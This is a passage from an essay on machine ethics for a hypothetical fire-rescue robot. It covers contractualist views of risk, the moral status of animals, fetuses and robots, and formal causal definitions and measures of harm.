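Small risks to many people cause a related problem for limited aggregation. Suppose the robot can either save Ana for certain or close a valve, which would remove a one-in-a-thousand risk of death from each of 5,000 people living nearby. Closing the valve saves five people on average. If we discount each neighbour's claim by the probability of death before testing its relevance, it is too weak to count against Ana's life, and the robot leaves the valve open. Francis argues that a small risk of death should always be relevant to certain death, because death is the harm each person faces. The neighbours' claims then add up, and the robot closes the valve. Frick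 had allowed that reasons other than individual complaints could favour saving the larger number in such cases. Francis replies that if those reasons give the right answers, the ex ante complaints are unnecessary.

Fried, in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, doubts that contractualists can find a stable position between the two views. People who do not know how things will turn out for them choose whatever gives them the best prospects, and in most cases this also maximises the total. In the burning store, for example, the workers' 40% and 30% are the utilitarian sums of 1.2 and 0.9 divided by three. The ex post view seems to prohibit nearly everything, because almost any useful activity, such as building a bridge, will eventually kill somebody who would have objected if they could have looked ahead. Fried accepts that the ex ante view and the sum can diverge when people know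 that the risks fall unevenly, as Ana does if she always works alone, but considers such cases exceptional. They may be more common in a workplace with fixed posts.

Some contractualists still defend the ex post view, and *The Luckless and the Doomed* argues that it remains viable despite these criticisms. Suikkanen proposes a compromise in which people make their complaints after the event, but can complain about the risks they had to live under as well as the injuries they suffered. Under the Room B rule, Ana could complain of her death. Under the Room A rule, all the workers could complain that they had faced an extra ten percentage points of risk. The designer would then have to decide how many people's extra risk could outweigh one person's death, which is close to the question contractualists hoped to avoid.

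A rule that was in everyone's interest beforehand also leaves unclear what its victims are owed afterwards. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, argues that ex ante contractualism has trouble explaining why people harmed by risky but useful activities should be compensated. Ana's family might be told that the rule had been a good bet for her, but that is a poor reason to deny them compensation.

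People also differ in how much risk they will accept. *Contractualism and risk preferences* (2020) objects that the ex ante approach ignores these differences, so some people could reasonably reject the risks it permits. The paper proposes calculating a population's average risk preference and permitting only risks below it. Suppose a carmaker wants its driverless cars to leave less room when they overtake cyclists. A third of cyclists would accept an extra risk of death of one in a million a year, a third would accept two in a million, and a third would accept six. The average is three, so the carmaker could add a risk of 2.5 in a million, although two thirds of the cyclists consider that too much. Using the median would lower the limit to two, but the most cautious third could still object.

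## Moral status: who counts, and how much

Adding up losses, comparing complaints and drawing lots all require deciding who counts. The discussion of the burning store has included the three workers throughout but mostly left out the site dog. Whether the dog should count depends on what gives a being moral status.

Most people also think that humans have a higher moral status than dogs. Philosophers call the highest degree full moral status. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody may kill or experiment on a being with full moral status, even to save several others, except perhaps when a very large number of lives are at stake. There is also a strong reason to help such a being, though it is weaker than the reason not to kill it. On some accounts there is also a reason to treat it fairly, whereas a farmer doesn't have to divide food fairly between cows and chickens.

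### What gives a being moral status

One proposed ground for moral status is sentience, the capacity to have pleasant or unpleasant experiences. DeGrazia (2022), in *Robots with Moral Status?*, argues that tormenting a cat for fun is wrong and that the harm to the cat is enough to explain why, so the cat must matter for its own sake. The same reasoning covers any animal that can suffer. It does not cover a car, which needs oil to run but has no point of view from which breaking down is bad, and DeGrazia thinks the same is true of plants. Sentience gives both the dog and Ana moral status, but it does not explain why Ana should have stronger protection.

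The personhood view does explain this. It gives full moral status to beings with sophisticated mental capacities, such as awareness of themselves over time or the ability to choose their own ends by reasoning. Kant held that nobody may treat a being with that ability merely as a means, which fits the common belief that people are not resources to use for each other's benefit. The view also avoids favouring humans just for being human, since an alien with the same capacities would have full moral status too.

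But newborn babies lack these capacities, and so perhaps do some people with the most severe cognitive disabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* defines this second group by stipulation, because philosophers disagree about whether anyone belongs to it. Eva Kittay sees no reason to assume that anyone does. Jeff McMahan thinks it very likely that some people do, because a brain develops gradually and its development can stop at any stage. Counting everyone with the potential for personhood would include babies, but not people whose impairment is permanent. Joel Feinberg also objected that the potential to become something doesn't confer the rights that come with being it, since a potential president of the United States has no right to command the army.

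If moral status depends on species membership, every human has it equally, since nobody is more human than anyone else. Some philosophers add that "human being" is itself a moral concept, which we learn partly by learning that human beings have names and that we don't eat them, even when they are dead. Critics reply that species depends on ancestry, DNA and who can mate with whom, and that it is hard to see why any of these should matter morally. A more general version of the view gives full status to every member of any species whose normal members are rational. McMahan tests this version by imagining chimpanzees with greatly enhanced minds. If these came to outnumber ordinary chimpanzees, the norm for the species would change, and the ordinary ones would gain full status without changing themselves.

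The remaining ground for moral status is relationships. Parents have special reasons to protect their own child, whatever the child's abilities, and T. M. Scanlon suggested that a "tie of birth" gives all humans a reason to treat each other as equals. This seems close to how people think about a disabled relative. However, a relationship gives reasons only to those who are in it. McMahan points out that intelligent Martians would have no tie of birth to a severely disabled human, and so no reason of this kind to respect that person. A rescue robot has no tie of birth to humans either. If a disabled worker's claim to rescue depended on that tie, it would be a claim on the people who programmed the robot, and would apply to the robot only through them.

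Most people want full moral status for all babies and disabled people but not for most animals, and no proposal achieves all of this. A designer may not need to settle the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests presuming that every human has full moral status, because people tend to underestimate the abilities of those with cognitive disabilities and wrongly excluding someone would be terrible. A robot that can barely count the people in a smoky room cannot assess their minds. The encyclopedia acknowledges a weakness in this approach, which is that it seems to imply that better tests could one day justify excluding someone.

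### Equal consideration and degrees of status

Singer argues in *All Animals Are Equal* that similar interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them. Equal weight can still lead to different treatment. Concern for children may require teaching them to read, while concern for pigs may require only food, space and the company of other pigs.

Kagan, in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, calls views of this kind unitarianism because they recognise only one moral status. He defends a hierarchy instead, arguing that the features that give a being moral status come in degrees, so a being with more of them should count for more unless something prevents it. He adds that animals still count for far more than people usually acknowledge, and that their present treatment is a moral horror.

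The two views differ most clearly on pain. Suppose the robot has one cooling pack, and the dog's burnt paw hurts exactly as much as Ben's burnt hand. Under equal consideration, Ben and the dog have the same claim to the pack, and if the paw hurts slightly more, the dog should get it. Under Kagan's hierarchy, Ben should get it in both cases.

When a human and an animal both face death, giving equal weight to equal losses can still favour saving the human. The philosopher Mark Michael considers a lifeboat from which someone can save either a human or a dog. He argues that treating the two equally does not make the choice arbitrary, which would follow only from the separate claim that their lives are equally valuable. A human who dies usually loses more years than a dog, along with plans and relationships that a dog cannot have.

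The same reasoning makes some human deaths greater losses than others. Singer accepts this, and in *Speciesism and moral status* (2009) he proposed replacing the belief that all human lives have equal value with a graduated view that covers both humans and animals. McMahan describes a way to limit the consequences. The size of the loss may matter in deciding whom to save, but killing a young person and killing an old one may be equally wrong, even though the young person loses more. A robot that followed this distinction could consider age when choosing which room to go to for a rescue, but not when deciding whether to trap somebody behind a fire door.

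Kagan's view has a similar problem, because ordinary adults also differ in their mental capacities. He replies that moral rules have to suit agents with limited knowledge, who would make too many mistakes with a finely graded scale. A workable scale might have about half a dozen levels, with all ordinary adults on the same level. Dogs might share a level with pigs and parrots, below great apes and dolphins. This reply may be weaker for machines, because Kagan accepts that agents who could judge minds more accurately might need more levels. A robot with good enough sensors would therefore weaken his reason for treating Ana and Ben as equals.

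Others reject the hierarchy itself. *All Animals Are Equal, But Some More Than Others?* (2020), a review of Kagan's book on the subject, disputes his premises that moral standing ultimately depends on agency and that unitarianism demands too much of us.

### The dog on the way to Room B

If a worker loses w by dying and the dog loses d, Room A scores 0.9w. Room B scores 1.2w − d, because the robot kills the dog on the way. A utilitarian therefore sends the robot to Room A only if d is greater than 0.3w.

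Researchers have tried to quantify such comparisons. Rethink Priorities' *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project* defines an animal's capacity for welfare as its welfare range multiplied by its lifespan. The welfare range is the difference between the best and worst states the animal can be in at a given time. Faunalytics' *The Moral Weight Project Explained* reports estimates of about 52% of a human's welfare range for pigs and 33% for chickens.

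There is no figure for dogs, so this example uses the pig's, 0.52. It also assumes that the dog has 8 years left, that each worker has 40, and that all of them live about equally well for their kind. The dog then loses the equivalent of 4.16 human years (8 × 0.52). The extra 0.3 of a worker saved in Room B is worth 12 human years (0.3 × 40), so the robot still goes there. The table shows how many dogs would have to be in the way for the robot to go to Room A instead. The last row gives a dog's welfare half the weight of a human's, as a hierarchy might.

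| Dog's welfare range, compared with a human's | Weight for moral status | Loss per dog, in human years | Dogs needed to change the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| 52% | 1 | 4.16 | 3 |
| 33% | 1 | 2.64 | 5 |
| 52% | 0.5 | 2.08 | 6 |

One dog isn't enough to change the choice, even if its welfare range equals a human's, unless the average numbers of workers saved in each room are close. If the chance of success in Room B were 48%, the robot would save 0.96 people there on average, and losing the dog would outweigh Room B's small advantage over Room A.

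When more animals are at stake, the calculation leads to conclusions that many people would reject. Suppose Ana has already escaped, and the robot can reach Ben and Carla only by killing a group of guard dogs. The expected rescue is worth 48 human years (1.2 × 40), so twelve dogs, at 4.16 each, would outweigh it. Halving the dogs' status only raises the number to 24. Someone who thinks that no number of dogs should keep the robot from Ben and Carla therefore has to supplement the hierarchy of status with either a limit on aggregation or a right to rescue that dogs lack.

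The estimates are open to dispute. Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* covers more than 90 traits in 11 farmed species, but many of the least understood traits are the emotional ones, which presumably matter a great deal here. Evidence that an animal lacks a trait is also rare. The project assumes that welfare consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experience, and someone who thinks it also includes knowledge or friendship would probably put humans further ahead. Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* describes its figures as placeholders, though the best ones available. Singer admits that comparisons of suffering between species can't be precise, but argues that they needn't be, because many practices harm animals far more than ending those practices would harm humans. The original fire is a fairly clear case of the reverse, in which humans stand to lose more.

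Equal status makes a bigger difference to people who believe in rights. If the dog has the same right not to be killed as the healthy person in the road in Kamm's antidote case, the robot may not kill it to reach Room B, even when Ben and Carla are the only people in the building. One can avoid this conclusion by holding that rights protect people from being sacrificed for the greater total good, while the treatment of animals depends only on that total. Kagan calls this kind of view restricted deontology. Under it, the robot would again weigh the harm to the dog as in the calculation above.

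### Who can be worse off

Defenders of a person-affecting view must first decide who counts as someone for whom an outcome can be worse. Despite its name, the view need not be limited to persons. If sentience is enough, the dog's death is worse for the dog and counts against Room B. If the ability to reason about one's own life is required, the death counts only through its effect on people such as the night watchman.

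The idea that an act must be justifiable to each individual it affects seems harder to extend to a dog, which cannot follow a justification. Scanlon proposed that a trustee could object on behalf of humans who are unable to judge reasons, and left open whether animals could have trustees too. A trustee for the dog could object that it would lose 4.16 human years if the robot went to Room B. But if the robot stays away, Ben and Carla each lose 24 expected years (0.6 × 40). Complaints are compared one at a time, and each dog's is weaker than Ben's or Carla's, so the robot would still go to Room B if there were twelve guard dogs with the same complaint.

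Suppose Ana is in early pregnancy. An early fetus has no experiences, so it doesn't yet count if moral status requires sentience, but it does if species membership or the potential for personhood is enough. If the robot counts the fetus as a full life, Room A scores 1.8 (0.9 × 2) and Room B scores 1.2, so the robot goes to Ana. If it leaves the fetus out, it goes to Room B. The robot chooses Ana's room whenever it gives the fetus more than a third of a worker's weight.

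There is a case for giving a fetus partial weight. Some philosophers think that losing a future matters only if one is psychologically connected to it, and an early fetus has little or no such connection. On the total view, the designer doesn't have to decide whether the fetus is already someone, because the future child's welfare counts either way. On a person-affecting view, that welfare may count fully or not at all, depending on when the fetus becomes someone.

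Attempts to protect disabled humans can unexpectedly affect the status of a fetus. Kagan gives some extra status to beings that are not persons but could have been, a property he calls modal personhood. BioEdge (2025) quotes the objection that a mature fetus's interests would then seem to matter more than the comparable interests of a severely impaired adult with similar mental capacities. The objection assumes that the adult never had the potential to be a person. Kagan could reply that the adult might have had that potential if things had gone differently, but he would then have to say how different things could have been for the possibility still to count.

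### Whether the robot itself could count

DeGrazia applies the same test to robots as to cats. A robot has moral status if it has interests, which requires sentience, and sentience requires consciousness. Since nobody knows which theory of mind and body is correct, he does not rule out that a machine made of metal and silicon could be conscious. The robot would not need to feel bodily pain, because frustration at failing to do something it wanted to do would be enough. But a robot that thought consciously and cared about nothing would have no interests, and therefore no moral status.

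Kamm challenged DeGrazia with the case of angel-like beings that have no pleasant or unpleasant feelings but prefer to act morally. Stopping them from doing so seems to frustrate an interest. DeGrazia replies that if they do not mind being stopped, they are invulnerable, and nothing can be done for their sake. He allows doubters to amend his test for moral status so that a conscious being with values also counts. Under the amended test, a conscious rescue robot that valued saving people but felt nothing when it failed would count.

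Finding out whether a robot is conscious is harder than finding out whether a lobster is, because robots share no evolutionary history with us. DeGrazia favours two tests that Susan Schneider developed with Edwin Turner. In the Chip Test, surgeons gradually replace parts of a patient's brain with microchips and ask whether any experience has faded. A sceptic could answer that if the chips copied the brain's functions well enough, patients would give the same reports whether or not their experience had faded. In the AI Consciousness Test, an interviewer asks the machine about subjects that should be hard to discuss without being conscious, such as life after death and out-of-body experience. The test requires restricting what the machine has learned from people. Language models train on enormous amounts of human writing, so a fluent answer from an unrestricted model is weak evidence of consciousness.

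Some philosophers would rather not wait for such tests. On a social-relational approach, moral consideration depends on how a robot appears to us and what part it plays in our lives. A robot that has worked beside a fire crew for years could then deserve some consideration that an identical robot still in its crate does not. An advantage of this approach is that it starts from things people can observe.

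DeGrazia rejects the approach, and the objection to the tie of birth applies here too. Moral status should give everyone a reason to protect a being, whereas a relationship with a robot gives only its crew a reason to protect it. A manufacturer could also strengthen the relationship by adding large eyes and a friendly voice, without making the robot any more capable of suffering. If the crew then kept the robot out of a dangerous room, Ben and Carla would bear the consequences of the crew's attachment.

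Whether the robot counts affects what it should do for others. It seemed obvious earlier that a robot should block the smoke with its own body to save people, because we assumed it had nothing to lose. If it is sentient, a utilitarian would count its loss too, but would still have it burn to save Ben and Carla unless it would lose more than both of them together. DeGrazia would give rights to a robot that understood its existence as a kind of story, with a past and a future, so a higher expected total would not justify destroying it. If it could also make its own decisions, it would presumably be allowed to refuse to go in, as people may refuse to die for strangers. On Kagan's view, a machine with capacities far beyond ours might even have a higher status than Ana. He finds the possibility of such beings humbling but not unacceptable.

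A manufacturer might try to avoid the conflict by building a robot that wants to enter fires. Petersen argues in *Designing People to Serve* that it may be permissible to create artificial people who love doing laundry, because they would pursue their own ends while serving ours. He objects to designing them to crave tasks that are dangerous for them, but notes that good engineering could often make a robot safe where a human would not be.

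His own argument makes that line difficult to defend. He says that making a laundry robot does not wrong it, because a robot with other desires would have been a different robot (the non-identity problem again). He also thinks it permissible to add a worthwhile life to the world even when better lives are possible. Both claims would seem to apply to a robot that enjoyed a few good years before dying in a fire it longed to enter.

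DeGrazia sees a more general dilemma, since the advances that make robots good at dangerous work may also make them sentient. He cites Joanna Bryson's view that we should take care not to create sentient robots. This seems to be good advice for rescue work, where robots are valuable largely because losing one does not harm a sentient being.

### Acting without knowing who counts

A designer who is unsure whether a being counts can multiply the being's possible loss by the probability that it counts. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* gives average estimates of the chance of sentience of about 93% for pigs, 88% for chickens and 47% for bees, although the figure for bees could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 91%. If the rescue robot has a 1% chance of being sentient, and if a sentient robot would lose as much by being destroyed as a worker would by dying, then destroying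 it counts as a hundredth of a worker's death, which is too small a loss to justify keeping it out of Room B.

The same calculation can include doubts about ethics. If the designer thinks there is more than a 30% chance that killing the dog is as bad as a worker's death, the robot should go to Room A. This treats the violation of a right as an amount of lost welfare, which many people who believe in rights would refuse to do.

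The main objection to this method is that tiny probabilities can determine the decision. Suppose a server in the burning store runs ten million simulated characters. There is a one-in-a-million chance that they are sentient, and if they are, each would lose as much as a worker. Their expected loss equals that of ten workers, so by this method the robot should carry out the server and leave Ben and Carla to die. Harsanyi's assumptions exclude outcomes so bad that any chance of them outweighs everything else, but they allow enormous losses.

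Over a thousand fires, rescues from Room B would save about 1,200 people, but repeating the choice would not average out the uncertainty about whether the characters are sentient, because they are sentient in all of the fires or in none. A robot that always saved the server would almost certainly let those 1,200 people die without benefiting anyone.

The designer could ignore any probability below a certain level, but applying this cut-off to each person separately would be dangerous. In the earlier valve example, it would mean ignoring the small risk to each of the 5,000 neighbours, and about five of them would die. It would be better to apply the cut-off to the chance that anybody is harmed. That chance is above 99% for the neighbours, if their risks are independent, and one in a million for the server.

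Caution does not settle where the cut-off should be. Presuming that every human counts does little harm, but presuming that every robot counts could lead to human deaths whenever a crew hesitated to risk a robot. The evidence may not settle it either. With a cut-off of 5%, a designer who relied on the average estimate for bees would have the machine protect a hive from fire, while one who relied on the lowest estimate would not.

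## Defining harm precisely enough for a machine

A designer who has decided who counts must still define harm. On the simplest definition, an act harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account. It suits a programmer because it requires only two numbers per person: how well their life goes given the act, and how well it would have gone without it. By this definition, a robot that shuts the fire door on Ana harms her.

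### Preempted harms and missed benefits

The account has trouble with harms that would have happened anyway. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him and he would have been no better off, so the account implies that the heart attack did not harm him. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before a rebel group was going to kill everyone in it. Philosophers call such cases preemption, because one cause acts before another can. The fire door with a second robot waiting to shut it is another example.

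The account also counts every missed benefit as a harm. If Batman buys golf clubs for Robin and then keeps them, the account implies that he harmed Robin, because Robin would have been better off with the clubs. By the same reasoning, a company harms the victims of a fire in the next town if it could have sent its robot there and didn't.

In 2012 Bradley called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with better-behaved concepts. Utilitarians could easily accept this, but designers who want a robot to follow "do no harm" would find it harder, as would regulators. Beckers and colleagues counted more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law.

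Nathan Hanna defended the account in *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom*, but De Villiers-Botha (2018) replied that the defence fails and that both problems have the same root. A proposed repair compares the act with the agent's doing nothing at all. *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* argues that this fails when an agent does several things at once. If a robot is carrying Ana with one arm and holding a door with the other, it isn't clear which of these it would have to stop doing to count as doing nothing.

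*The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* raises a more basic objection. It argues that in most ordinary cases it is neither true that the victim would have been better off if the agent had acted differently, nor true that the victim would not have been. The original fire seems to be such a case, since the robot might have failed to save Ana anyway. Formal models avoid this difficulty by assuming that hidden facts, such as the state of the floor outside Room A, determine what would have happened, and by assigning probabilities to those facts.

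### Causal models

A causal model is a list of variables with a rule for calculating each one from the others. Background facts from outside the model make up the context. To find out what would have happened if a machine had acted differently, the modeller replaces the rule for its action with the alternative action and recalculates everything that depends on it.

The main example in Beckers and colleagues' paper is a driverless car that detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. It could alert its driver, Bob, but the manufacturer's standard allows a driver ten seconds to react and the car would crash in eight. The car steers into the safety fence and Bob is injured. If it had done nothing, he would have been injured much more severely. The model has five variables. In every row except the last, 1 means yes and 0 means no.

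| Variable | Meaning | Rule | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A stationary car is in the way | Set by the context | 1 |
| F | Bob's car steers for the fence | Same as C | 1 |
| FH | It hits the fence | Same as F | 1 |
| CH | It hits the stationary car | 1 if C is 1 and FH is 0 | 0 |
| O | How things turn out for Bob | 0.5 if FH is 1; 0 if CH is 1; otherwise 1 | 0.5 |

If we set F to 0, the car misses the fence, CH becomes 1 and Bob's utility is 0. His utility is 0.5 when the car hits the fence, so the counterfactual comparative account implies that steering into it did not harm him.

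Beckers and colleagues use a broader definition of causation that Halpern developed earlier. It lets the modeller change the act while holding some other variables at their actual values. If changing the act produces a different outcome for any set of held variables, the act caused the actual outcome rather than the different one. (A further condition removes irrelevant parts of a cause.) In Bradley's example, the cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If the modeller holds fixed that the cannonball did not kill him and removes the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

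### The default utility

Broader causation solves the problem of preemption but not that of the golf clubs, since keeping the clubs clearly caused Robin not to have them. For that, Beckers and colleagues add a default utility, a level of welfare below which an outcome can count as harm. An act harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- the person's actual outcome is below the default utility; and
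- the act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

If Robin's default is having no clubs, Batman does not harm him by keeping them. If Robin is Batman's caddy and has received a set at the start of every season, the default is plausibly having clubs, so keeping them does harm him. Similarly, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one, even though the causal model is the same in both countries.

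The paper also defines strict harm. An act that harms someone is strictly harmful only if the alternative, with nothing held fixed, would have left the person at least as well off. Suppose Bob's default is being unhurt, which is worth 1. His actual outcome is worth 0.5, which is below the default, and the table shows the result under each comparison.

| Alternative to steering into the fence | What the modeller holds fixed | Bob's outcome | What this comparison shows |
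|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | The stationary car is not hit | 1 | Harm |
| Do nothing | Nothing | 0 | The harm is not strict |
| Alert Bob | Nothing | 1 | Strict harm |

The first row describes an impossible outcome, because a car that kept going straight would have hit the obstacle. The definition still allows a comparison with that outcome, so under the definition the car harmed Bob. If doing nothing was the only alternative, the harm was not strict, and the manufacturer can argue that the car was justified because it prevented something worse.

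Bob replies that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved into the oncoming lane and back unharmed. If "alert the driver" is added to the list of actions and Bob is right about his driving, the harm is strict. Beckers and colleagues do not try to settle the dispute, but their model shows that it is about which actions the car had available and how well Bob drives. Bob's driving could be tested in a simulator. The list of actions is more awkward, because a manufacturer could avoid a finding of strict harm by giving its cars fewer options.

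The same two choices arise when a rescue causes an injury. In an example from Seana Shiffrin, Veronica pulls Betty out of a river and breaks her arm. If the only alternative was to let Betty drown, Veronica did not harm her. If Veronica could have pulled her out without breaking the arm, whether she harmed Betty depends on the default. The broken arm is a harm if the default is that Betty is safe and uninjured, but Beckers and colleagues think it quite defensible to set the default at drowning, since getting out alive is presumably all that matters to Betty. The same question applies to the robot that breaks Ben's wrist during a rescue.

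### Measuring harm

A machine that has to choose between harmful actions needs to know how much harm each one does. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, which they later expanded, give a formula:

harm = max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

Here u(o) is the utility of the actual outcome, u(o′) is the utility of the outcome the person would have had under the alternative, and d is the default. If several comparisons meet the causal condition, the harm is the largest result. For Bob, the harm is min(1, 1) − 0.5, or 0.5.

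When the alternative outcome is lower than the default, the formula measures harm against the alternative, so nobody does harm by failing to reach a level that was out of their reach. Suppose the customary tip is $20, but a diner can tip only in cash and has only $5. The diner does the waiter no harm by leaving $5, and $4 of harm by leaving $1.

Minimising harm can lead to a different choice from maximising welfare. Suppose full health has a utility of 1. A medicine keeps a patient stable at 0.5, while surgery restores full health but carries a small risk of death. Surgery has the higher expected utility, and it also does less expected harm if the default is full health. But if the patient has lived with the medicine for years and the default is 0.5, the medicine does no harm and surgery does some expected harm, so a machine that minimises harm prescribes the medicine. The formula can therefore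 justify the cautious choice, but only if someone has decided that 0.5 is an acceptable default.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, developed a rival definition that stays closer to the counterfactual comparative account. They use a default action instead of a default utility, and measure harm by how much better off the person would have been if the machine had taken the default action. Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a death rate of 20%, but Richens and colleagues report that doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1.

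If the default action is no treatment, Treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies after taking it would also have died without it. Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered untreated.

Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default utility and compare each treatment with every alternative. If a patient's responses to the two treatments are independent, four fifths of the 20% who die after Treatment 1 would have lived with Treatment 2, so Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients. Treatment 2 harms all of the 20% of patients it kills, including those the disease would have killed later, because it preempted the disease.

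The two definitions differ in more than one way. An intermediate calculation separates these differences by comparing each treatment with every alternative while ignoring preemption.

| Method | Harmed by Treatment 1 | Harmed by Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compare only with no treatment (Richens and colleagues) | 0% | 10% |
| Compare with every alternative, ignoring preemption | 16% | 16% |
| Compare with every alternative, including preemption (Beckers and colleagues) | 16% | 20% |

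The treatments tie in the middle row because, under each, 16% of patients die who would have survived under the other. Beckers and colleagues' explanation of the doctors' preference therefore depends entirely on the patients who would have died of the disease anyway, whereas Richens and colleagues' explanation does not involve those patients.

Richens and colleagues propose that a machine maximise expected utility minus λ times expected harm, where λ measures its aversion to harm, rather than minimise harm alone. If survival is worth 1, Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so any aversion to harm favours Treatment 1. In a model of the drug aripiprazole, based on trial data, they found that lowering the dose could reduce expected harm by 90% while reducing the effect on symptoms by only 2%.

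They also prove a theorem about machines that score only actions and outcomes. A designer could teach such a machine to treat a death after Treatment 2 as worse than a death after Treatment 1, and it would then choose well for today's patients. But under fairly weak assumptions, some change in how the treatments work would always lead the machine to do more harm than necessary with no gain in welfare, even if the designer retrained it. The theorem does not show that such a change is likely, and it depends on their definition of harm. Still, it is a reason to give a machine knowledge of causes as well as a list of penalties.

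### Objections to each definition

Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default action, a hospital can avoid all harm by treating nobody. This is true, but Richens and colleagues' machine also counts the patients it saves. No treatment scores 0.5, so it beats Treatment 2 only if λ is above 3. A very cautious designer might choose a value that high, and the machine would then let an additional 30% of all patients die to avoid killing any itself.

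Beckers and colleagues also object that a default action can never count as harmful. Suppose a doctor follows the standard guideline and the patient has a rare allergic reaction to the drug, far worse than the original illness. If following the guideline is the default, the doctor counts as having done no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that a default action is only a baseline, like the placebo in a drug trial, and need not be the right thing to do. To judge whether the drug harmed the patient, one should compare it with no drug.

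This answer is reasonable, but it means that a person has to choose the baseline for each question. Their treatment of preemption also requires a choice, because the modeller counts only some of the routes by which an act affects the victim. They describe two cases with identical equations. In one, a thief steals $1 from a man and so prevents another thief from stealing $2. In the other, someone shoots a captive dead to spare him death by torture. Most people would say that the thief harmed the man, but Richens and colleagues accept the view that the shooter did not harm the captive. They therefore ignore the prevented theft but count the prevented torture. Beckers and colleagues complain that this gives the modeller too much freedom. A later paper on such methods, *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026), accepts that there is often no single correct notion of harm and that choosing one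 can require a value judgement.

Richens and colleagues in turn argue that their rivals' definition counts some harmless choices as harmful. A soldier is drowning, and an officer on the bank could swim out to him. One enemy sniper will shoot if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot if he doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. If we hold fixed that the first sniper did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier. It even counts this as strict harm, since the soldier would still have died if the officer had actually attempted a rescue. The definition could likewise imply that a robot harmed a person in a room by staying out, even if opening the door would have brought down the roof.

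The default utility can also hide a harm. If someone steals $100 from Bob and a sympathetic colleague gives him $100, he ends up where he started. If that level is the default, the theft does not count as harming him. Richens and colleagues also think it odd to say that Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients when it leaves nobody worse off than no treatment would. In their view, it is just less effective for those patients. The 16% figure also depends on Treatment 2 being available. Without it, Treatment 1 would harm nobody on either definition, so stocking a second drug could make the first count as more harmful. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* proposes comparing only the alternatives relevant to the question at hand. This might help, but someone would have to tell the machine which alternatives are relevant.

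Another, practical objection is that checking every alternative and every set of variables to hold fixed can take exponentially longer as the model grows. Beckers and colleagues expect most real cases to need only a few variables. Richens and colleagues point out that even their simple drug model allows any dose on a continuous scale, so it is impossible to try every alternative.

### What the data can show

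Both definitions require facts that nobody can observe, because no patient both takes a drug and goes without it. In a trial of either treatment, 50% of untreated patients and 80% of treated patients would survive. The share of patients who died with the treatment but would have lived without it could be anything from 0% to 20%. Only knowledge of how the drugs work can distinguish the harmless treatment from the harmful one.

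It is also hard to find out how much harm a machine expects an action to cause. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that an observer who watches a machine's choices and their results can generally infer only a range for this expected harm. An inspector could therefore watch a robot at hundreds of fires and still not know the exact figure.

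In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) argue that decision-makers should stop using such comparisons. Their example has three options for managing tuberculosis and six outcomes, ranked from death (1) to a complete cure (6).

| Option | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Death (1), for one sixth of patients | Latent infection (4), for five sixths |
| Strong antibiotics | Highly resistant infection (2), for half | Cure with side effects (5), for half |
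| Weak antibiotics | Less resistant infection (3), for five sixths | Complete cure (6), for one sixth |

Strong antibiotics help at least half of patients compared with no treatment, so they help at least as many as they harm. The same is true of weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. But weak antibiotics leave at least two thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would. A doctor who always switched to the option that helped at least as many patients as it harmed could end up choosing one that harms most of them.

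Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing average utilities instead, which a trial can estimate and which never produce a cycle. Their example is a strong objection to counting the people harmed without considering how badly, but a weaker one to the formulas above, which measure the size of each loss. A machine that always uses the same default action, or considers all its options together, gives each option one score, so its preferences cannot form a cycle. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines both a harm rate, the proportion of people harmed, and a harm value, the expected size of their loss. Sawant and Stensrud acknowledge that average utility also has a difficulty. If the outcomes are worth 1 to 6, all three options average 3.5, but spacing the values differently, without changing their order, can put any of the three on top.

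### Harm to many people

The expanded version of *Quantifying Harm* argues that the obvious way to extend the formula to a population, multiplying each person's possible harm by its probability and adding up the results, often conflicts with what people prefer. Suppose driving at the speed limit carries a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash per trip, and driving at 80% of the limit halves that risk. If death is bad enough, a driverless car that minimises expected harm will always choose the slower speed. Most people would rather have a car that drives at the limit, even after hearing the figures.

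Beckers and colleagues therefore replace each probability with a weight that can be higher or lower than the probability. If the weight for a one-in-two-million chance is zero, the only harm left is the delay, and the car drives at the limit. This describes the drivers' preference but does not show that a manufacturer should follow it. Over a billion trips, the faster cars would kill about 1,000 people and the slower ones about 500, so a manufacturer using this weighting would ignore about 500 additional deaths. The answer also depends on how finely the designer divides up the possibilities. If the model lists several million equally likely combinations of weather and traffic separately, each is too improbable to count, and the delay disappears from the calculation as well.

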